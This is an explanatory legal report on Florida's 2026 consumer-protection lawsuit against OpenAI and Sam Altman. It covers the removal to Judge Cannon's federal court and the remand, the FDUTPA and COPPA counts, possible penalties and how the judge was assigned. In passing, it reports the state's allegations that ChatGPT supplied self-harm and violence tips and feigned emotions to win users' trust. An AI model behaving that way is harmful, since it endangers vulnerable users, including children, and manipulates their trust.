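# Florida's Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Its Time Before Judge Aileen Cannon

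## The case in outline and how US courts divide the work

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it posed serious dangers to users, including children. Florida filed the case in state court in rural Highlands County and relied only on Florida law. A month later OpenAI moved the case to federal court, a step called removal, and it came before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. In September she ordered it back to state court, which is called a remand. Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the court decides the case.

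### From the investigation to the injunction motion

The lawsuit grew out of an investigation that Uthmeier announced on X on April 9, 2026. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) quoted him as demanding answers about activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". FSU is Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and injured several others on April 17, 2025.

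Later that spring, the Office of Statewide Prosecution added a criminal investigation of OpenAI to the inquiry, based on prosecutors' initial review of chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom the state identifies as the gunman. Uthmeier's office announced it in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The investigation has run separately from the state's civil lawsuit because only a criminal investigation can end in charges. It was still open when the state filed its civil complaint on the morning of June 1. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office described the civil case as the first that any US state had brought against the company.

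OpenAI removed the case to federal court on July 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida objected on July 10. It asked Cannon to return the case to Highlands County and to make OpenAI pay the state's costs and attorney's fees, arguing that the company had no objectively reasonable basis for removal, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling, according to Mealey's' *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Both sides had finished their written arguments by July 31.

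Cannon had ruled for Florida and sent the case back to state court by September 10, the date of the Mealey's article *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She concluded that her court had no jurisdiction over the state's claims. Dickerson (2026) reported the same outcome four days later in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The case therefore spent at most ten weeks in federal court, and Cannon had the complete arguments for no more than six of them.

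Florida filed a motion for a temporary injunction with the circuit court in Highlands County on Monday, September 28, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The motion is part of the June 1 case and did not start a new one, as Rohrer (2026) noted in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Press accounts differ somewhat on how much the state wants. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, describe the request as a halt. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes it more conditionally, as a ban on developing models without third-party guardrails and on offering ChatGPT to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) shows the motion as the latest step in its timeline and lists it as under deliberation.

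### The parties

The formal plaintiff is the Department of Legal Affairs, the state agency that the attorney general heads. Its authority to sue comes partly from the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's main consumer protection statute, and partly from the attorney general's power to bring common law claims in the public interest. (Common law comes from judges' decisions rather than statutes.) Before suing under FDUTPA, the department must investigate and determine that an action would serve the public. The department states in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) that it did both.

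Diane K. Oates, an assistant attorney general in Miami, signed the complaint. Along with the government's own lawyers, it lists three from a private firm, Keller Postman: Ashley Keller in Coral Gables, Florida, and Jessica Beringer and Alex Dravillas in Chicago. The two Chicago lawyers needed the court's permission to appear in this case. States have often hired outside firms for large suits against industries or big companies, most famously against the tobacco manufacturers in the 1990s.

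The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Altman. The number of entities reflects the company's history. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a "capped-profit" company in 2019 that limited what investors could earn, and in October 2025 completed a restructuring that removed those limits. Its main business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. All five entities were formed under Delaware law and have their principal place of business in San Francisco. Florida describes their roles as follows.

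| Defendant | Role that Florida assigns to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Nonprofit parent that governs the organization, sets its safety mission and publishes the "Model Specifications", its policies for developing and deploying models |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Overarching for-profit company that builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group that owns the core intellectual property and profits from it |
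| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo that benefits from ChatGPT's development and sale |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group that develops and commercializes ChatGPT and manages its subscriptions |

These descriptions matter because a Florida court cannot give orders to a California company without personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that particular defendant. Florida's "long-arm" statute grants it only where the defendant has certain ties to the state. The Florida Attorney General therefore pleads a tie for each entity, and adds that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including thousands in Highlands County and tens of thousands under 13. The ties look uneven, because OpenAI OpCo runs a subscription service that Floridians pay for, whereas the specific allegations against OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Global are mostly about ownership and profit. Florida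 tries to make up for this by alleging generally that all the defendants together design, operate and market the product.

As a rule, a chief executive is personally liable for a company's wrongs only if the plaintiff shows that the executive took part in them. Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, chose which features went into production, and pushed out one version, ChatGPT-4o, without sufficient safety review. It wants him held liable alongside the companies, although one of the ten counts, for fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

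### State courts, federal courts and the move between them

The United States has two parallel court systems, state and federal. Each state runs its own courts, which handle most American litigation, from traffic offenses and divorces to murder trials and consumer fraud. In Florida, a large civil case starts in one of 20 circuit courts. The Tenth Judicial Circuit covers Highlands, Hardee and Polk counties. Florida pleads that it seeks more than $50,000, which puts the case above the limit for county courts, the level below circuit courts. Appeals go to a state district court of appeal and, in limited categories of cases, on to the Florida Supreme Court, which has final authority over the meaning of Florida law.

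Federal courts can hear only the kinds of cases that the Constitution and Congress have assigned to them. Most civil suits between private parties qualify in one of two ways. Federal-question jurisdiction covers cases that arise under federal law. Diversity jurisdiction covers disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000, even if state law governs the entire dispute.

Although Florida is suing a group of California companies, OpenAI could not use diversity jurisdiction to move the case to federal court, because the Supreme Court has held since the nineteenth century that a state is not a citizen of any state, including itself. OpenAI needed a federal question instead, and it pointed to the part of the complaint that draws on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal statute on collecting data from children under 13. One federal claim can be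 enough to move a whole lawsuit, since a federal court with jurisdiction over that claim can usually also decide state claims that arise from the same facts.

The Florida Attorney General anticipated this and included a paragraph in the complaint disclaiming any federal claim, even one that a reader might infer. The paragraph explains that the complaint cites federal statutes only to show what counts as unfair or deceptive under Florida law.

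A defendant removes a case to federal court by filing a notice there, normally within 30 days of receiving the complaint, and telling the state court. No judge has to approve the transfer, and the state case stops at once. But a defendant may remove only a case that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court, and must show this if the plaintiff contests it. A federal judge who finds that the court lacks jurisdiction must remand the case to state court, no matter how far it has progressed or how convenient it would be to keep.

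Cannon's order did not decide whether Florida's allegations are true, because a court without jurisdiction has no power to do so. The remand put the parties back roughly where they had been at the start of July, before a Highlands County judge, with the state's demand for a jury trial still in place.

The choice of court still matters to both sides because it determines who the judge is, where the jurors come from, which rules of procedure apply and which judges hear an appeal. It can also cause a long delay, which Florida complained about in July.

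### A state enforcement action and a class action

Florida's lawsuit is not a class action, in which one or a few private people sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. A judge first has to certify the class by finding that the claims are similar enough for one trial and that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers can fairly represent the rest. If a class action succeeds or settles, class members share the money, often by filling in a claim form, and those who did not opt out generally lose the right to sue over the same thing.

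Florida's case is an enforcement action, in which a public authority sues to make a company obey the law. The attorney general decides what to plead and whether to settle. Individual ChatGPT users are not parties, and there is no class to certify. There is also no settlement fund, claim form or deadline for consumers, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. That could partly change because the state is seeking damages on behalf of Floridians as well as for itself, but it would first have to win or settle the case.

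The remedies differ too. Florida wants permanent court orders against the practices it complains of and a finding that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state amount to a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety). It also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA, which a private plaintiff could not collect. New Mexico's suit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives some idea of the sums that can be at stake in such cases. Tom's Hardware reported that New Mexico, which kept its case in state court, won a $375 million penalty from a jury and then, in August 2026, a further $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance.

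The state's role as plaintiff also affects the fight over removal. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 made it much easier to move large class actions into federal court, and it also covers "mass actions" by 100 or more plaintiffs. But in *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a suit with a state as its only plaintiff is not a mass action, even if the state seeks money for its citizens' losses. If a group of Florida parents had brought a large class action over ChatGPT, OpenAI could probably have moved it to federal court much more easily.

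### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately answer an Associated Press email seeking comment on the day of the filing, according to the AP report published by PBS as *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The papers OpenAI filed before Cannon in July addressed jurisdiction, not whether ChatGPT is safe. OpenAI argued that the children's privacy count arises under federal law however Florida labels it, and that applying COPPA to what it called "artificial intelligence research services" raised a novel question, Tom's Hardware reported.

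OpenAI's defense in other litigation is the nearest guide to its view of the underlying accusations. Three suits over the Florida State University shooting are before a federal court in Florida, and OpenAI has asked that court to dismiss them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable when someone puts factual information to criminal use, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. A ruling there would not bind the judge in Highlands County, but two of the state's ten counts also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. The Florida Attorney General explicitly pleads that it is one under Florida's strict liability law, which imposes liability for a defective product without proof that its maker was careless.

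## Florida's consumer protection claims and the children's privacy law inside them

The first four of Florida's ten counts rest on FDUTPA, which covers trade in any good or service, so they do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. The statute bans unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices in trade or commerce but leaves courts to interpret those terms. Courts must give "due consideration and great weight" to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and the federal courts read a similar ban in federal law, according to Justia's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023).

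Florida argues that OpenAI is engaged in trade even with people who use ChatGPT for free, because they give it valuable data in return. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees a large group of social media cases in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted a similar theory about Meta. She restated it in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describing the alleged exchange of personal data for use of Facebook and Instagram as Meta's "primary trade or commerce". Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), FDUTPA's definition of trade also includes nonprofits, so the OpenAI Foundation cannot avoid these counts merely by being one.

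### Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices

Count I alleges unfair practices. The Florida Attorney General takes the test from *PNR v. Beacon Property Management* (2003), in which the Florida Supreme Court described an unfair practice as one that goes against settled public policy and is immoral, unscrupulous, oppressive or "substantially injurious to consumers". The state also pleads a more demanding test from *Porsche Cars North America v. Diamond*, a 2014 appeals court decision. Under that test, the injury must be substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

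Florida lists ten practices that it considers unfair. Several concern children, to whom OpenAI allegedly offers unsuitable content with inadequate age checks or none, and without their parents' consent. Others concern ChatGPT's answers and behavior. Florida alleges that users can easily get tips on eating disorders, self-harm and mass murder, that some features encourage compulsive use, and that the chatbot feigns human emotions to win users' trust. The rest concern OpenAI's conduct, such as releasing ChatGPT without enough safety testing or warnings.

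The *Porsche* test would make it easier for OpenAI to defend itself, because the company could argue that ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people outweighs the harms Florida alleges. Whether users could have avoided those harms probably depends on who they were. An adult asking for a news summary can check it against another source, but a 12-year-old in a long, emotional conversation with a chatbot is much less able to avoid harm.

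In Count II, which alleges unconscionable practices, Florida borrows a test from contract law. Under *Basulto v. Hialeah Automotive*, a 2014 Florida Supreme Court decision, a contract is unconscionable only if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favor the other side. Florida argues that users had no meaningful choice because OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and does not give people a reasonable chance to understand how ChatGPT works. The state adds that children cannot realistically bargain over a contract.

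The state has more trouble showing that the terms themselves are unfair. It alleges that OpenAI misled users about safety and failed to build in adequate protections, but neither is a contract term. Count II lists almost the same practices as Count I and does not identify a clause that is too favorable to OpenAI. Florida also alleges that the conduct would "shock the conscience", a looser standard that does not depend on a contract. But if the court requires the *Basulto* test, Count II looks like the weakest of the four counts.

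Count III alleges deception. Florida must show a statement, omission or practice that was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Because the test is how a reasonable person would likely react, the state should not need to prove that a particular user believed a particular advertisement.

The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, properly tested and able to carry out complex tasks. One advertising campaign shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre family farm, and another shows it advising a family's tamale business on pricing, staffing and mechanical problems. Florida alleges that these advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The state also treats the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language as a false claim to be human-like, and accuses OpenAI of hiding risks to children, including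 addiction and cognitive decline.

OpenAI has two fairly obvious replies. One is that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice near the message box saying it can make mistakes, although a notice inside the product may not cure a misleading advertisement. The other is that some of the statements are "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable person to take literally. That defense fits Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" better than it fits OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a court could test against evidence because it concerns a specific group and a specific default setting.

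Meta raised the puffery defense, along with six others, against 29 states that accused it of deceiving the public about Facebook and Instagram. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the deception claims before trial, reasoning that they could go ahead if even one misstatement raised a real factual dispute. Florida was not one of those states and her ruling did not apply FDUTPA, but similar reasoning would help Florida, which has pleaded many statements and needs only some of them to survive.

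### How Florida builds a state claim on COPPA

Count IV has the same title as Count I, "Unfair and Immoral Acts or Practices", but a different legal basis. FDUTPA allows the state to prove a violation by showing that a defendant broke another law against unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, which in this count is COPPA. A Florida appeals court described this way of proving a violation in *Rollins v. Butland* (2006), according to case notes published by the law firm Syfert.

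COPPA does not apply to every website that a child happens to visit. It covers an online service that is directed to children, and also one whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida relies on actual knowledge in Count IV. An operator that COPPA covers has five main duties:

- Give notice of what information it collects from children, how it uses the information and when it discloses it.
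- Obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information.
- Let parents review the information and refuse further use of it.
- Avoid making a child hand over more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity.
- Keep the information confidential and secure.

For consent to be "verifiable," the operator must make a reasonable effort, given the available technology, to ensure that a parent has received the notice and agreed. Asking a child to tick a box would not be enough.

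Florida alleges that ChatGPT starts collecting personal data as soon as someone begins a conversation, even without an account, and so before the user or a parent has seen any terms. Once the user has an account, ChatGPT's "memory" feature stores personal details for later conversations. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has collected ages, locations, audio and video recordings and health information from children under 13 in this way, without telling their parents or getting their consent.

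Under the 2025 edition of Florida's statutes, the state may base a violation of FDUTPA on another law "as of July 1, 2017", a limit the complaint does not mention where it cites the provision. The limit probably does not defeat Count IV, because Congress passed COPPA in 1998 and the duties to give notice and obtain consent were in place well before 2017. But it could prevent Florida from relying on the FTC's 2025 changes to its COPPA regulations.

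As a fallback, Florida alleges that protecting young children's personal information is established public policy, both nationally and in Florida. If a judge agreed, OpenAI's data collection could be unfair under the ordinary test in Count I, even if the state could not rely directly on COPPA.

Florida states in paragraph 30 of its complaint, "No federal claims are being asserted." It repeats the point for Count IV in paragraph 234, saying it "does not assert a claim pursuant to its authority to enforce" COPPA. These disclaimers became central to the dispute over whether the case belonged in federal court.

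### Florida's different approach in its Meta case

Florida did sue Meta under COPPA itself, as well as under FDUTPA. The state's previous attorney general, Ashley Moody, filed that case in federal court in Florida in the fall of 2023. On the same day, more than 30 other attorneys general filed a nearly identical suit in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). Florida's case then joined the others before Gonzalez Rogers for pretrial proceedings, and Moody wanted it to return to Florida afterward.

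COPPA authorizes a state attorney general to sue in federal court on residents' behalf. Under the law, the general federal venue rules determine which district may hear the case. Because Meta is a California company, Florida had to show that a substantial part of the events behind its COPPA claim took place in the Florida district where it sued.

In November 2024, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Florida had filed its COPPA claim against Meta in an unsuitable district. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that the work COPPA requires of a company, such as giving notice and obtaining consent, plausibly begins at the corporate offices where engineers write the code. Collecting data from children in Florida was not enough on its own to bring the claim there. She dismissed it, and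 Florida would have had to refile in a suitable district, such as Meta's home district in Northern California.

The FDUTPA claim survived. Gonzalez Rogers found that Meta had deliberately done business in Florida by using people's locations to sell targeted advertising to local organizations, including Walt Disney World and the Orlando Magic basketball team. The Florida court could therefore hear the state-law claim against Meta, but not the federal one.

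OpenAI is based in San Francisco, in the same federal district as Meta. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, a direct COPPA claim against OpenAI would probably have had to be filed there too. Whatever its reason, Florida pleaded only state law this time, which allowed it to file in Highlands County.

Another part of the 2024 ruling could help some of the OpenAI companies. Florida had also sued Meta Payments, a subsidiary, arguing that it was part of a "common enterprise" with the rest of Meta. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that shared offices and executives supported this theory, but she dismissed Meta Payments because Florida had not explained how its own conduct contributed to the alleged violations. OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Global, which Florida ties to ChatGPT mainly as owners, could make a similar argument, though a Florida state judge would not have to follow the ruling.

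In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and to pay more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026) reported that Uthmeier called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm to children and promised to go to trial.

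In October, Florida asked a state court to make Meta verify users' ages and curb addictive features. It argued that Meta's settlement with the other states showed that the company could do so, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. WUSF's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026) described the request as a demand for concessions beyond those in the national settlement. Florida had moved for a temporary injunction against OpenAI less than two weeks earlier.

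### What OpenAI knows about its users' ages

The hardest part of Count IV to prove may be OpenAI's actual knowledge. Florida alleges that the company knows children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it does so "on information and belief", meaning that it believes this but cannot yet confirm it. It also alleges that OpenAI knows these children can open an account by entering a false date of birth. Both allegations could be true without OpenAI knowing that any particular user is under 13, and COPPA refers to actual knowledge that the operator is collecting information "from a child".

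Gonzalez Rogers explained this requirement in her June 2026 ruling in the other states' case against Meta. It is not enough that a company should have known a user's age, but a court can infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence. "Willful blindness", meaning deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact, also counts.

The states in that case had evidence about particular accounts. Some users had changed their listed birth date to one that made them under 13. Human reviewers had flagged other accounts after looking at profiles and photographs, and Meta had software that could link flagged accounts to others that probably belonged to the same person. In a 2020 internal memo, a Meta employee warned that the company's approach to COPPA "incentivizes not knowing" which users were under 13.

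Meta replied that this evidence showed only suspicion. It produced an employee's report that about 70% of accounts whose birth date changed to under 13 seemed to be involved in fraud, with users trying to get the accounts deleted to hide it. Gonzalez Rogers decided that the question had to go to trial. If evidence this detailed did not establish actual knowledge without a trial, Florida will need much more than the general allegation in its complaint to win on Count IV. It may be able to get stronger evidence through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents.

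ChatGPT could also produce evidence that is less common on social media, because children may tell it their age. Florida alleges that OpenAI has collected ages that children typed into conversations. OpenAI could respond that no employee read those messages and that the company does not know a child's age merely because its software processed the message. The FTC has said that operators can gain actual knowledge from answers that reveal a child's age indirectly, such as answers to a question about school. That guidance helps Florida, although the agency wrote it in 1999, long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

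Florida complains that ChatGPT's data collection begins before users sign up. But users without an account have not given OpenAI a date of birth, so it is harder for the state to show that OpenAI knew they were children, unless their conversations made it clear.

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Its spokesperson responded to Florida's suit by pointing to an age prediction tool and to tools that help parents monitor their children's use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The system uses account information and user behavior to estimate whether a user is under 18, and applies stricter content settings to users it estimates are minors.

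These measures weaken Florida's allegation that ChatGPT has no age checks, but they do not fully answer Count IV. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, while COPPA protects children under 13, so OpenAI could correctly identify a minor without knowing whether it needed a parent's consent. A statistical estimate may also fall short of actual knowledge, as Meta argued about its own account-matching software. But if OpenAI's records strongly suggested that particular users were 10 or 11 and the company chose not to investigate, Florida could argue willful blindness.

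Meta argued that COPPA did not cover data it had gathered before learning that a user was under 13. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this, reasoning that a company usually has to collect some information before it can discover a child's age. If a Florida court agreed, OpenAI could be liable for keeping or using a child's earlier conversations after it learned the child's age. Florida alleges that ChatGPT by default uses conversations to improve itself, so the same reasoning could affect training data as well as the memory feature.

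### Injunctions, damages and penalties

Under FDUTPA, the state can sue for three main remedies: a declaration that a practice is illegal, an injunction to stop it, or consumers' actual damages. Under the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), the court also has broad powers to make other orders, such as reimbursing consumers, striking out unfair contract terms or placing "reasonable restrictions" on a defendant's future activities. An injunction applies throughout Florida unless the court orders otherwise.

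For Count IV, Florida wants a permanent order barring OpenAI from collecting or processing data from children under 13 unless it complies with all five of COPPA's main duties. OpenAI could find such an order difficult to follow without better age checks, because it would first have to identify the children. Florida's proposed wording does not limit the ban to children whose age OpenAI actually knows, so it would go further than COPPA does for a general-audience service.

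Damages may be modest by comparison. Florida courts usually measure actual damages under FDUTPA as the difference in value between what a consumer was promised and what the consumer received. A subscriber could claim part of the price, but someone who used ChatGPT for free has no price to recover and would need to put a value on the data.

Civil penalties could be much larger. The maximum under current law is $10,000 for each willful violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Florida Statutes* (2026). "Willful" is unusually broad here because it includes cases in which a defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida must still prove actual knowledge of a child's age to establish a COPPA violation under Count IV, but it would not need to prove that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law. Penalties can also apply to a company's agents and employees, so Altman could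 face them too.

The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the penalty provision does not define what counts as one. For example, if 20,000 Florida children under 13 used ChatGPT and each child counted as one violation, the maximum would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. That hypothetical number of children is at the low end of the "tens of thousands" that the state alleges.

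| Assumed unit of violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each of 100 misleading advertisements | 100 | $1 million |
| Each of 20,000 children | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Missing notice and missing consent, counted separately for each child | 40,000 | $400 million |
| Each conversation, at 50 per child | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

These are maximums, and a court could award far less. At $500 per child, for example, the penalty in the second row would be $10 million. A separate provision raises the cap to $15,000 for violations that victimize people aged 60 or over or people with certain disabilities, or that target military families, according to the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024). Florida requests penalties only under the $10,000 provision.

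Penalties under the $10,000 provision go into Florida's general budget, according to the penalty section in the Florida Senate's 2023 edition. The court can waive them if a defendant has already fully compensated the people it harmed.

OpenAI could also try to limit what it owes by proving that a violation was a genuine error that happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. Florida could then recover only what the company gained from the violation. OpenAI's age checks would be important evidence for this defense. The company is less likely to succeed by arguing that Florida sued too late, since the state generally has at least four years to sue and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three and a half years before Florida sued.

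### Why FDUTPA does not cover deaths and injuries

Much of the complaint is about suicides, shootings and other physical harm. Yet section 501.212 of the Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026) still excludes any "claim for personal injury or death" from FDUTPA. According to Syfert, federal judges in Florida have cited the exclusion in cases over medical and consumer products, including *T.W.M. v. American Medical Systems* (1995) and *Jovine v. Abbott Laboratories* (2011).

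The exclusion should prevent Florida from using Counts I to IV to recover damages for death or bodily injury. Its effect on penalties and injunctions is less clear. OpenAI could argue that Counts I and II are really personal injury claims, because the most serious harms Florida describes are physical. The state could reply that penalties and injunctions punish and stop a business practice, and don't compensate anyone for an injury. That reply seems stronger for Count III, where the wrong is a misleading statement, and strongest for Count IV, where the wrong is collecting a child's data without a parent's consent.

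The same section exempts publishers and others who spread information on behalf of someone else without actually knowing that it breaks the law. That exemption is a poor fit for OpenAI because Florida is suing over the company's own advertising and over answers that ChatGPT itself generates. Florida must use its negligence and product liability counts to seek compensation for deaths and injuries.

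## How a Highlands County case came before Judge Cannon

Florida filed its lawsuit against OpenAI in Highlands County, and OpenAI moved it to federal court. Federal law determined which courthouse would receive the case, and the court's software randomly assigned it to Judge Cannon.

### Florida's choice of county

Highlands is an inland county of about 100,000 people. In paragraph 20 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General briefly justifies filing there by stating that the claims "accrued in Highlands County", meaning that the events giving the state a right to sue took place there. The paragraph cites Florida's venue statute for out-of-state companies, which allows a plaintiff to sue such a company where it has an agent or other representative, where the claim accrued, or where any disputed property is located.

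Paragraph 18 adds that OpenAI's alleged violations occurred in or affected more than one of Florida's judicial circuits, including the one that covers Highlands. This bears more on who may sue than on where, because FDUTPA generally leaves violations within a single circuit to the local prosecutor and lets the attorney general's department act when they extend beyond it.

If having thousands of ChatGPT users is enough for a claim to accrue in a county, Florida could have filed almost anywhere in the state. The venue paragraph does not explain why Florida chose Highlands. Plaintiffs often consider who the jurors will be and how busy the court is, but they do not have to give their reasons. OpenAI can still ask the state court to move the case to another county for the convenience of the parties or witnesses, or in the interest of justice.

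### Why the case went to Fort Pierce

Under sections 1441 and 1446 of Title 28 of the US Code, a defendant that removes a state case to federal court must file its notice in the federal district and division that cover the place where the case is pending. Florida has three federal districts, and Congress put Highlands County in the Southern District, which also includes Miami. The Southern District court's *Internal Operating Procedures* (2017) place Highlands in the Fort Pierce Division, together with Indian River, Martin, Okeechobee and St. Lucie counties.

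Florida's choice of county therefore also determined where a federal case would go. Even the other two counties in Highlands County's state judicial circuit, Polk and Hardee, belong to a different federal district.

| County of filing | Federal court that would receive a removed case |
|---|---|
| Highlands | Southern District, Fort Pierce Division |
| Polk or Hardee | Middle District, Tampa Division |
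| Leon, which includes the state capital and Florida State University | Northern District, Tallahassee Division |
| Miami-Dade | Southern District, Miami Division |

Florida seems unlikely to have filed in Highlands County to get the case before Cannon, although its lawyers could have worked out that a removal from there would lead to Fort Pierce, where she sits. The complaint disclaims any federal claim, and eight days after the case arrived, the state asked her to send it back to state court.

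OpenAI could only choose between staying in state court in Highlands County and moving to federal court in Fort Pierce. It filed its notice of removal on July 2, 31 days after Florida sued. The 30-day deadline runs from when a defendant formally receives the complaint, which can be days or weeks after the filing, so the notice was not necessarily late. Every defendant that had been served also had to agree to the move.

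If Cannon had kept the case in federal court, OpenAI could also have asked for a transfer to its home district in Northern California. Federal courts can transfer a lawsuit to another federal district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses, while a Florida state court can move a case only to another court in Florida.

### How the court assigns judges

In the Southern District, software assigns new cases by drawing a judge's name at random from a list called a "wheel". Each division has its own wheel. Under the 2017 procedures, the clerk of court has no discretion over the draw, and nobody learns the judge's name until after the filing. This system is meant to prevent lawyers from choosing their judge.

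A random draw is easy to predict when the wheel has only one or two names, and the Fort Pierce wheel has historically been small. In 2013 no judge was based in the division, so the court relied on volunteers from elsewhere. Its *Administrative Order 2013-88* (2013) put three judges on the wheel: Donald Middlebrooks, Kenneth Marra and Jose Martinez. Cannon took over Marra's seat in 2020 after he moved to part-time senior status, according to Stet News' *Judges Marra and Rosenberg to step down from federal court* (2025). She is based in Fort Pierce.

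The roster of duty judges, who cover urgent matters, gives some idea of who handles Fort Pierce cases now. Under the court's *Administrative Order 2025-93* (2025), Cannon and David Leibowitz, a Biden appointee, alternate months as duty judge in Fort Pierce throughout 2026. Their backups are Middlebrooks and Ed Artau, who share the same duty in West Palm Beach. Cannon was on duty in July, when OpenAI removed the case, but that is not why she got it, because new civil cases are assigned through the wheel.

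The roster does not show how many of these judges also take Fort Pierce's civil cases. Cannon's chance of getting Florida's lawsuit was one in two if she and Leibowitz split those cases equally, and one in four if all four judges did. If she took all of them, the lawsuit was certain to go to her once OpenAI removed it to federal court. Her chance was probably at least even, because she is the only one of the four based in Fort Pierce and it is practical for a local judge to hear local cases.

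The court had faced questions about its assignments before. In 2023 it assigned Cannon the criminal case in which federal prosecutors accused Donald Trump of illegally keeping classified documents. The case had begun in the neighboring West Palm Beach Division. The chief clerk, Angela Noble, said that the court had followed its normal procedures and that half of Cannon's cases came from West Palm Beach, according to The Western Journal, a conservative website citing a New York Times report.

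Noble also told Florida Bulldog (2023) that the court assigns even related cases at random. The news site noted that the rules allow other kinds of assignment, which it thought left room for manipulation. For example, the 2017 procedures let a judge transfer a case directly to any colleague who agrees to take it. But Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Cannon's own division, so the ordinary rules are enough to explain how she got it.

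### Judge Cannon's background

Before she became a judge, Cannon was a federal prosecutor, mainly in Fort Pierce. According to WPTV, she prosecuted 41 cases in the Major Crimes Division starting in 2013 and later worked on criminal appeals. The station also reported that she had been a member of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization. Trump nominated her in 2020, and the Senate confirmed her that November, nine days after the election he lost to Biden.

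Cannon became nationally known for two rulings in Trump's favor. The first came in 2022, after the FBI seized documents from Mar-a-Lago, his home in Palm Beach. At Trump's request, she appointed an outside reviewer, called a special master, and temporarily barred investigators from using the documents in their criminal inquiry. WPTV reported that some experts thought she had shown Trump undue deference. A federal appeals court reversed her within three months, holding that she had no jurisdiction over his request.

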